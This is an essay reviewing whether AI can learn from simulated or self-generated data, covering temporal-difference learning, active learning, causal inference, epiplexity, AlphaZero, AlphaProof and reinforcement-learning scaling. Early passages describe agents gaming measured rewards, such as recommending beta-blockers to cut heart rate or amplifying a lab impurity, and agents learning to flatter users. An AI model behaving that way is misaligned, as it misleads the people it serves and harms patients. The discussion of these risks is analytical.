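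Silver and Sutton accept that new drugs will still need trials that nobody can finish overnight. They list this among the safety benefits of their approach, as a natural brake on how fast AI could improve itself. The same delays would also slow useful discoveries, which is in some tension with their promise of scientific progress at an unprecedented pace.

Part of their answer is a method that Sutton introduced in 1988, temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward it can expect from each situation s. After an action takes it to a new situation s′, it updates the estimate:

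V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. If a backgammon move leads to a position the agent already rates as poor, it can lower its estimate of the previous position without waiting to lose. A medical agent could learn the same way from an early blood test. But it first needs data on how the test result relates to survival years later, and somebody has to wait those years at least once to collect it.

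A late reward also makes it hard to tell which action led to it. In the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel explains that simple reinforcement learning on a language model has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. AlphaGo could look ahead from each position and find a better move every turn. Nobody can replay a patient's treatment with one dose changed, so an agent in the real world would have to look ahead using a world model, and would inherit that model's errors.

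Learning by trial and error also means making mistakes, and some of them hurt people. An agent that doesn't know a dose is poisonous could learn this by recommending it to someone who then takes it. Silver and Sutton admit that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They reply that a learning agent could notice that it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. That would help with harm that builds up slowly and can be undone, but it would not protect the first person who takes a poisonous dose. Developers could let agents practise dangerous tasks in simulation or in a sealed laboratory, which is another reason learning from the real world is unlikely to replace simulation altogether.

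Finally, an agent may improve the measurement without achieving the goal. Beta-blockers lower a person's resting heart rate without making them any fitter, so an agent rewarded for lowering heart rate might recommend them. Silver and Sutton would rely on the user to notice the mistake and on adjustments to the reward to correct it, though they concede that this offers no guarantee. It should work when the user can see what went wrong, as with a bad cake, but it is less reliable when the harm is hidden. An agent that learns from users' satisfaction could also learn to flatter them.

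Rewarding an AI for laboratory measurements prevents it from succeeding by flattering human raters, but measurements can still be misleading. In 2023 a Korean team claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, partly because its electrical resistance dropped sharply. Other groups traced the drop to an impurity, copper sulphide. An AI running an automated laboratory and rewarded for drops in resistance might have learned to make more of the impurity until someone measured another property.

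## The view that real-world data will stay the bottleneck

Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to have plenty of data once they start acting in the world. Some sceptics agree that the data has to come from the world but think it will stay slow and expensive to collect, no matter how clever the systems become or how many chips they run on. They are sceptics only in a loose sense, since none of them thinks simulation is useless, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs an AI company and expects AI to fit most of a century's medical progress into a decade.

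### Building a simulator takes real data

Timothy B. Lee, answering Isaac King in Understanding AI, argues that nobody can build a realistic simulator without first collecting a lot of real data. Suppose an AI system designs rockets by launching them in a simulated world. No computer can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the programmers have to leave out details, and they can't tell which ones are safe to leave out unless they know how real rockets fail. Lee's examples of failures are a part that can't withstand the temperatures it meets, fuel that sloshes in its tank and pushes the rocket off course, and a step missing from the pre-launch checklist. Programmers who understood these problems could put them in the simulator, but by then engineers could already avoid them. The simulator would still lack any failure that nobody had thought of.

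The third flight of SpaceX's Falcon 1, in 2008, failed in much the same way. A new engine kept producing a little thrust after it shut down, which pushed the first stage into the second. Engineers had fired the engine on the ground, but air pressure at sea level hid this thrust, so a simulator based on those tests would have omitted it too. SpaceX lengthened the delay before the stages separated, and the next flight reached orbit.

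The flight before that supports Lee's argument less well. It failed in 2007 because of sloshing fuel, a danger the engineers knew about and had ranked eleventh on their list of risks. A simulator that solves the equations for liquid in a tank will produce sloshing without anyone programming it as a special case. So simulators can reveal consequences of known physics that nobody foresaw, just as chess programs find moves their programmers never imagined. Lee's argument still holds for effects the programmers left out, and for human slips like the missing checklist step.

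A defender of simulation can also reply that a little real data may support a lot of simulated data. Waymo, for example, had driven 20 million real miles and 20 billion simulated ones by 2021. Lee accepts that simulation works for simple mechanical tasks and that AI could help people build better simulators. But he rules out an AI system becoming far better than any human by practising in a simulated world that nobody checks against the real one. He leaves open the possibility that engineers could simulate, test, correct the simulator and simulate again. That could greatly reduce the number of real tests, though we can't tell from his argument by how much.

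The cycle breaks down when nobody can run the test. Lee imagines Chinese planners who want an AI system to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. They could build a digital model of the strait, but they couldn't hold practice invasions to find out where the model is wrong. They would also have to predict how millions of people would behave. Lee sees the same difficulty, on a smaller scale, in running a company or negotiating a contract.

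### Facts that the laws of physics don't supply

The planners would be missing plain facts as well, such as where Taiwan's troops are and whether it has weapons they don't know about. The same problem comes up in physics, even for someone who knows the exact laws and has unlimited computing power. (Nobody has: an exact calculation for the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt would have more terms than there are atoms in the universe.)

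Silicon's band gap, the energy an electron needs to break loose and carry current, is about 1.1 electronvolts in a pure crystal at room temperature but about 1.7 in amorphous silicon, whose atoms have no regular pattern. Impurities matter even more for other properties. Replacing one silicon atom in five million with phosphorus lowers the electrical resistance by a factor of several hundred thousand. A physicist can calculate the properties of an ideal crystal, but can't tell from the equations which impurities a particular piece of silicon contains.

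Information theory has an exact version of this point, the data processing inequality:

I(S; f(X)) ≤ I(S; X)

S is the state of the system, X is everything on record about it, and f is any computation on those records, including a simulation. I(S; X) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. The inequality means that a simulation can extract information already in the records but can't add any, so more computing power won't reveal the impurities if the records contain no trace of them.

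Even so, the kind of rereading that Yudkowsky and Soares describe can still be useful, because old records, like those of Mercury's orbit, often contain information that no one has noticed. A designer can also avoid the problem by controlling the material. Chip makers refine silicon until it has less than one foreign atom in a billion and then add a known dose of phosphorus, so they know what is in it. They can also measure the resistance of an unfamiliar lump in seconds.

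So the argument shows that some observation is necessary, but not that it has to be slow. How fast it can be depends on the system. A tumour the size of a grape contains roughly a billion cells, many with different mutations. Doctors can't refine it like silicon or take it apart to examine every cell while it is in the patient.

### What more intelligence can't speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies an idea from economics to AI. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks an AI system far cleverer than people would likewise be limited by something other than intelligence. He lists five possible limits: the slowness of the outside world, a shortage of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, the unwillingness of people and institutions to change, and physical laws.

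The speed of the outside world matters most when each experiment depends on the one before. If developing a drug takes ten successive rounds of animal tests, each lasting six months, it takes at least five years, even if the thinking between rounds takes no time. A hundred laboratories could develop a hundred drugs in those five years, but none of the drugs would be ready sooner. Similarly, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, after large trials.

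Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics, where clever people have proposed many theories but have too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, he thinks the problem is more the quality of the data than the amount. When he measured proteins himself, he often couldn't tell which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell.

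Complexity limits prediction because in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If δ is the error in the starting measurements, a is the largest error anyone can tolerate, and λ is the rate of growth, a forecast remains useful for about

T = (1/λ) × ln(a/δ)

If errors double every two days, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. More computing power doesn't help once the starting measurements are the main source of error. But this limit applies only to detailed forecasts. Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas very well even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

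Even so, Amodei expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests to him that talent matters more than long experiments. Many of the discoveries are independent, so researchers could work on them in parallel. He guesses that powerful AI would make them at least ten times as often. Experiments take time and some have to follow others, so he does not go as far as a hundred times, and he is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year.

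One of his main examples is weaker than it looks. He says people had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Researchers noticed the repeated sequences in 1987, but didn't show that they were part of an immune system until 2007, when they exposed bacteria to viruses. A team identified another essential piece, a small RNA molecule, in 2011, and the editing method followed in 2012. Cleverer people might have run these experiments sooner, but they would still have had to run them. The tenfold figure is one experienced biologist's judgement, and nobody has measured anything like it.

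Amodei's limits therefore rule out an overnight transformation, but he expects AI to work around many of them in time. It might learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or develop simulations that better predict how a drug will act in people. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and say that nobody knows how many of the remaining delays a much better thinker could avoid. They are right, but that uncertainty is also a reason not to assume that it could avoid many of them.

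Amodei was no more cautious in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says he thinks "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for millions of copies of such a system, is only a few years away.

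### Knowledge that comes only from use

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which needed a few hours of self-play, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better driving software let developers test in more realistic conditions, which gave them better data and then better software. But a mistake on a public road can kill someone, a risk absent from self-play, so each round of driving could be only a little more ambitious than the last.

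Narayanan and Kapoor's example from medicine shows why developers can't simply rely on records. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had partly learned to detect that a doctor already suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such errors are hard to catch in complex models, and that auditing methods will improve but aren't good enough yet.

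Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of what organisations know is tacit: experienced staff know it but have never written it down. An AI system may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each company, and privacy rules and commercial secrecy make it hard to pool the lessons. New knowledge about people and societies may require experiments on them, from drug trials to tests of economic policy. They don't think societies will or should let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

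Reed (2026) applies a similar idea to AI training in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the internet has plenty of advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Training a model on that advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the big exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself.

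Reed argues that even if future models learn more from each example, this won't help where there are no examples. He doesn't think developers can solve this by simulating the practice, because an isolated AI system couldn't tell whether it was really improving. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known test. He also thinks some of the data doesn't exist yet, such as how millions of customers will respond to a new product.

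The hardest objection for Reed is that a system could finish training knowing little about a job and then learn it quickly at work, as people do. He doubts that developers could perfect such a learning method without testing it on a wide range of real problems. This seems less convincing than the rest of his case. Developers could test the method on games and subjects the model had never seen, and people learn jobs that didn't exist when the human brain evolved. A new driver needs only months of practice, and a company that trained one good AI driver could copy it into every car. An AI system would still need access to real work, but perhaps not for long. Copies in thousands of companies could also learn at the same time, if those companies agreed to share what the copies learned.

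Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how quickly AI changes the economy. They say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. It therefore allows for a very capable model that learned mostly from generated data, but if it is right, we can't assume that such a model could soon run hospitals or set economic policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed little, though one qualification has become more prominent. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that an AI system can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. It says only in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, where AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Narayanan (2026) includes this exception in the opening claim of *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he gave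 in Seoul in July, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind. He still told Persuasion in 2026 that AI would transform the economy over decades.

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a study of Anthropic that provides some evidence on self-improvement. As quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the study and removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Critics quoted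 in *Iron Makes Iron* point out that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

Even if the estimate is right, it fits what the sceptics expect. A computer can easily score attempts at well-specified tasks, so Reed would expect models to improve at those first. Narayanan observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Stronger evidence against the sceptics would come from a field like drug development, if researchers using newer models needed far fewer rounds of experiments for each successful drug.

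## What a chosen experiment teaches that observation does not

Researchers can develop a new drug or alloy in fewer rounds of experiments if they choose each experiment well. The simplest mathematical version of this problem is active learning, in which a learner picks which examples to get answers for. In passive learning, it learns from whatever examples it is given, as a language model does with text that people have already written.

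### Ten tests instead of a thousand

Suppose a material cracks above a certain load, and an engineer wants to find that load to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the engineer has only records of samples that happened to carry random loads, they can only place the cracking point between the heaviest load a sample survived and the lightest load that broke one. With n records, this gap is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the engineer needs on the order of 1,000 records.

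An engineer who can choose the loads would start at 0.5. If the sample cracks, the cracking point is below 0.5 and the next test is at 0.25. If it holds, the next test is at 0.75. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width. Twenty tests would narrow it to less than a millionth, and matching that precision with random records would take about a million of them.

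The saving comes from using each result to choose the next test. Control over the loads isn't enough by itself, because an engineer who fixed an evenly spaced set of loads in advance would also need about 1,000 tests. The drawback, which Amodei describes in biology, is that tests that depend on one another can't run at the same time. If each test takes a week, the ten tests take ten weeks, while a laboratory with 1,000 machines could test the whole evenly spaced set in one. A compromise is to test in batches. A first batch of 31 loads divides the range into 32 parts, and a second batch of 31 divides one of those parts into 32 again, so 62 tests give the same accuracy in two weeks. Choosing tests well therefore saves materials and machine time more reliably than it shortens the wait for results.

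### How noise shrinks the advantage

With simple halving, one early wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half for good. Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, describe a method that tolerates wrong answers by keeping a probability for every possible cracking point. All points start equally likely. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and the first sample cracks at 0.5. The engineer multiplies the probability of each point below 0.5 by 1.8 and of each point above by 0.2. The engineer then tests at the point with half the total probability on each side, which is now about 0.28 rather than 0.25 as in simple halving. If the first answer was wrong, later tests will gradually shift the probability back above 0.5.

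*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the average number of tests that the best methods of this kind need:

log₂N / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A reliable yes-or-no answer carries up to one bit of information. If a share p of answers is wrong, each carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy, so telling N positions apart takes about log₂(N) / (1 − H(p)) tests. With 1,000 positions, the number of tests rises from 10 to about 19 if 10 per cent of answers are wrong, and to about 343 if 40 per cent are. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms. Unreliable answers also make random records less useful, so choosing the tests is still much more efficient.

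Engineers often care about rarer failures, which take more tests to locate. If samples crack 5 per cent of the time below some load and 15 per cent of the time above it, the main term of the formula in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives just under 500 tests.

Noise does more damage when it gets worse towards the cracking point. Samples from a real factory differ slightly, so they almost always hold at light loads and crack at heavy ones, but near the cracking point the result is close to a coin toss. A search by halving sends most of its tests there. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, measure the error as the extra predictions an engineer would get wrong compared with someone who knew the true cracking point. After n tests, the best possible error falls at these rates:

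chosen tests: n^(−κ/(2κ−2))
random tests: n^(−κ/(2κ−1))

κ is larger when the probability of cracking changes more slowly around the cracking point. Castro and Nowak think κ = 2 is the most likely case in practice, because small measurement errors would produce it. The error then falls as 1/n with chosen tests and as 1/n^(2/3) with random ones. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 chosen tests or 31,600 random ones. The saving is still large, but ten chosen tests are no longer enough. As κ grows, both rates approach 1/√n and the advantage disappears.

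An engineer who knows only the overall share of wrong answers can't tell whether they cluster near the cracking point. *Activized Learning* (2011) cites a proof by Kääriäinen that, with so little information, no one can guarantee more than a constant-factor saving. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, avoided this limit by letting the learner decline to make uncertain predictions, for a controlled penalty. This restores the exponential savings without assuming that noise is low. It would suit an engineer who can avoid loads near the cracking point, but it doesn't help one who needs to know exactly where that point is.

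For some questions, choosing the tests helps little, even when every result is reliable. Suppose a bridge shakes dangerously only in a narrow band of wind speeds, covering a thousandth of the possible range. A test outside the band shows only that the band isn't there, so finding it may take about 1,000 tests. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) classes intervals like this as "hard" problems, in which choosing the tests gives almost no improvement. But once an engineer knows one wind speed inside the band, she can quickly find both edges by repeated halving. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) makes the related point that asking for a counterexample can be exponentially more useful than asking about chosen points. An observation, such as the record of one accident, could therefore replace about 1,000 planned tests.

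### A treatment that only looks harmful

In these examples, random records eventually give the right answer. When the question is about cause and effect, they may never do so. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, and doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe cases but only 20 per cent of the mild ones. The treatment raises the chance of recovery from 30 to 50 per cent in severe cases and from 70 to 90 per cent in mild ones. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

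| | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The treatment helps everyone, but someone who sees only the bottom row would think it harmful, because 58 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 62 per cent of untreated ones. The treated group does worse because doctors give the treatment mostly to severely ill patients, who are less likely to recover anyway. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of both the treatment and the outcome.

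A randomised trial removes the problem by assigning treatment with a coin toss. Each group then has about the same mix of severe and mild cases, so 70 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 50 per cent of untreated ones. The coin toss also balances any other differences between patients, including ones nobody has thought of.

More records of the same kind would only make an analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, so a careful analyst might attribute the apparent harm to chance. With a million patients, the standard error is only 0.1 points, and the analyst would be almost certain that the harm was real. A trial of 200 patients would almost certainly get the direction of the effect right.

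### When records are enough

The hospital's records would be enough if they included severity. An analyst could compare treated and untreated patients within each group, find a 20-point benefit in both, and average the results. The general formula is

P(recovery if everyone gets treatment t) = Σₛ P(recovery | t, s) × P(s)

where s is the severity and P(s) is the share of all patients with that severity. For the treatment this gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%, the same as the trial.

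This works only if the analyst has recorded every important common cause of treatment and recovery. Each group must also contain both treated and untreated patients. If doctors had treated every severe case, the records would not show how severe cases do without treatment. The analyst must also avoid adjusting for the wrong things. For example, if the treatment works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure afterwards would hide the benefit. The records alone usually can't show whether the analyst has met these conditions, so someone needs to know how doctors decided whom to treat.

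Chance sometimes assigns people to groups as a trial would. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for a limited number of places in its public health insurance programme, and researchers later compared winners with losers. An effect can also be too large for a hidden cause to explain. No trial has made randomly chosen people smoke for decades, but smokers in early studies died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers. A hidden cause could explain this difference only if it was about ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

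Records are also enough for prediction if nobody changes what they do. As long as the doctors go on choosing patients in the same way, about 58 per cent of treated patients will recover, and a model that predicts this will be right. Its predictions become wrong when someone uses them to decide whom to treat.

A language model that reads the report of a well-run trial can also learn the treatment's effect as well as if it had randomly assigned the treatment itself, even though the report is observational data for the model. Silver and Sutton's agents would therefore gain most from running their own experiments where nobody has yet run the right one, or where the result depends on a particular patient or machine.

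A learner that can run its own experiments may need only a few. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments can identify all the causal relations among N variables, which is about 11 for 1,000 variables. So few are enough because each variable can be given a different ten-digit binary number. One observational study shows which variables are directly linked. In each of the other ten experiments, the researcher randomises every variable that has a 1 in a particular digit. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of them and not the other, which shows the direction of any link between them.

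The proof assumes that there are no hidden causes, feedback loops or bias in who takes part. *Disentangling Observed Causal Effects from Latent Confounders using Method of Moments* (2021) shows that with hidden causes the worst case is one experiment for every variable. The proof also counts experiments, not measurements, and each experiment could need a great many subjects. Above all, the researcher must be able to randomise hundreds of variables at once. A biologist may be able to alter many genes at once in a dish of cells, but no government could randomise hundreds of features of its economy. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the number of experiments needed rises from 11 to 999, according to Eberhardt and colleagues.

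### Why a simulated trial can't settle the question

Running the trial on a computer would not by itself avoid these difficulties. Suppose programmers fit a simulator to the hospital's records but leave out severity. Even if they assigned a million simulated patients to treatment at random, the simulator would again produce recovery rates of 58 and 62 per cent. If they instead wrote in a 20-point benefit, the simulated trial would show a 20-point benefit. The simulator's random numbers add variety but, as the data processing inequality implies, no information about real patients.

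A simulation can contain facts that are missing from the hospital's records, such as how a drug binds to a protein, but only if someone measured them elsewhere or derived them from physical laws that earlier experiments established.

Simulated data are still useful. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the rules alone. In a sense, the rules already settled every question about the game, but AlphaZero started without their consequences, which take an enormous amount of computing to work out.

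### What a limited learner gains from computation

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this kind of gain. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of the information in a single object, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By that measure, all the games AlphaZero ever played contain little more information than its short training program and the random seed. The paper argues that this measure misses what AlphaZero learned because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

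Their alternative depends on how much computing the observer can afford. Suppose someone wants to send a dataset X using as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns probabilities to the data, and then the extra bits the receiver needs to recover the data exactly. Among programs that run within a time limit T, the best one, P*, has the smallest total:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

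Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of extra bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure the observer can find in it. The average number of extra bits P* needs is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that still looks random. An alternating string of zeros and ones has very little of either, while a long string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity.

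Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method is to plot the loss during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small if the data are random and the loss never falls, or if the pattern is trivial and the loss falls at once. It is large if the network keeps improving for a long time. A more rigorous method gives lower estimates but usually ranks datasets in a similar order.

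Researchers tested the idea on simple simulated worlds called cellular automata. Each world is a row of 64 cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran each rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned everything there was to learn, and under rule 30 they learned nothing, because they couldn't distinguish the results from random noise. Under rule 54 they improved slowly and steadily, and the data had high epiplexity. The three simulations took the same amount of computing and used almost the same program, so a developer can't assume that a model will learn more from a longer or more expensive simulation.

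A model can also learn a skill that the simulator doesn't have. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols using a table of probabilities for which symbol follows each one, and the researchers hid part of the table from the model. The program only had to look up the probabilities, but the model learned to use the rows it could see and estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Similarly, a simulator that generates symptoms from diseases might train a model to infer diseases from symptoms, though the diagnoses would be only as good as the simulator.

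The gain depends on the learner as well as the data. When Finzi and colleagues let a model work through rule 54 one step at a time and gave it enough computing power, the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because the model had found the rule and could run it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to banking. A simulator of financial crises can teach a risk model a lot if the model is trained only on the simulated crises, but the measured structure can collapse if the model also gets the simulator's code. Such training is most useful to a learner that lacks the rules or the computing power to run them every time.

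### What the theory proves

The mathematical results are much weaker than one might expect from the experiments. They assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. On that assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that a short program can turn a few random bits into a long string that looks random to any observer with realistic computing power. But they also prove that such strings have almost no epiplexity, so such an observer can learn almost nothing useful from them.

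They prove separately that the amount of structure in some data grows with the size of the dataset, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic, so doubling the dataset adds a fixed number of bits. They estimate far faster growth for natural text. The proof also doesn't identify any such dataset. The evidence that a simulation can create a lot of structure comes from experiments like the one with rule 54. They think there is probably no general limit on how far the structure a learner finds can exceed the length of the program that made the data, but they haven't proved this.

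The link between epiplexity and useful skills is also supported only by experiments. In the most direct test, Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board first. The board-first data were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on them did about as well as the moves-first models at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This is encouraging, but both tasks involve chess, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

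Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the data are true. Cellular automata and chess follow their rules exactly, so whatever a model learns about them is correct. But data from a simulator of patients or rockets with one wrong equation could have as much epiplexity as data from an accurate one, and a model could spend a long time learning detailed structure that real patients or rockets don't have.

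## Training in environments that computers reproduce exactly

Exact environments such as chess and formal proof avoid the problem of fidelity, and they provide the strongest evidence so far that AI systems can learn from data they generate themselves. Training in them still takes computing power, and somebody has to supply tasks worth practising.

### How AlphaZero taught itself chess

AlphaZero started with random moves and no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then explores 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions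 so far. The share of the 800 that begins with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which the program uses to choose moves for both sides.

Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 2 per cent. If the search finds that the sacrifice leads to strong positions, it might spend 300 of its 800 continuations there, so π gives the move 37.5 per cent. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, and the software adjusts the network to reduce

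(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

where the sum runs over all possible moves a. (The full formula also has a small term that stops the network's parameters from growing too large.) Reducing the squared term improves the prediction of the result. Reducing the other term brings the network's probabilities closer to those from the search. The network will then suggest the sacrifice straight away in similar positions, and the search can look further ahead.

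AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, about 1,360 a second. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the leading chess program, and the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish. Chess programmers complained that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual time limit. DeepMind responded in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

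The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero from scratch for each game.

### From games to proofs

Every chess game starts from the same position, so a program can generate its own practice material by playing itself. An AI system for mathematics needs many different problems, and people have written very few in a form that a computer can check. DeepMind produced more for AlphaProof by training a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a programming language for proofs (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The model translated many of them in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements.

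Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm. If the translator turned a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof could still practise by disproving it. The system randomly chose whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked every step.

AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters. It first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps in proofs written by people. The main stage of training worked as AlphaZero's did, with proof steps in place of moves. The network suggested steps and estimated how hard the rest of the proof would be, a search tried the suggestions, and the network learned from the successful proofs and disproofs. Each step subtracted one point from the score, which encouraged short proofs. If a proof split into several parts, only the longest counted, so dividing a problem up brought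 no extra penalty.

This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days. AlphaZero's chess training took about 1,900 TPU-days, on much older chips. The training also made AlphaProof more efficient. By the end, it could solve about 30 per cent of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more search steps.

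For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated simpler or more general variants and trained on them before trying the original again. This raised the share of problems solved on two difficult tests by 15 percentage points compared with a 12-hour search on one chip, but it could take hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. However, it needed days of computation, and people had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard while working in ordinary language. AlphaProof's developers acknowledge that it has limits on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025).

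AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can go well beyond the human proofs it started with. But it still needed human text for its initial training, and a million problems written by people for later training.

### Attempt, check, update

Language models can train in a similar way without a search program. A developer gives the model a problem and has it write, say, 16 solutions. For mathematics, software compares each final answer with the known one. For programming, the software runs the code against a set of tests. For a task on a computer, such as buying a particular pair of shoes from a practice website, it checks whether the model ordered the right pair. AI companies now pay outside firms to build many such environments.

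In a common method called GRPO, the software scores each attempt by comparing it with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

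To find out how far this kind of training can go, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They mostly trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. Its accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

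R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct after training with compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises. With B at 2, roughly the value for their best method, three times C_mid gives 90 per cent of the possible gain and ten times gives 99 per cent, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

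In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. The ceiling for the best method was 0.61, so the model would fail about two attempts in five however long it trained.

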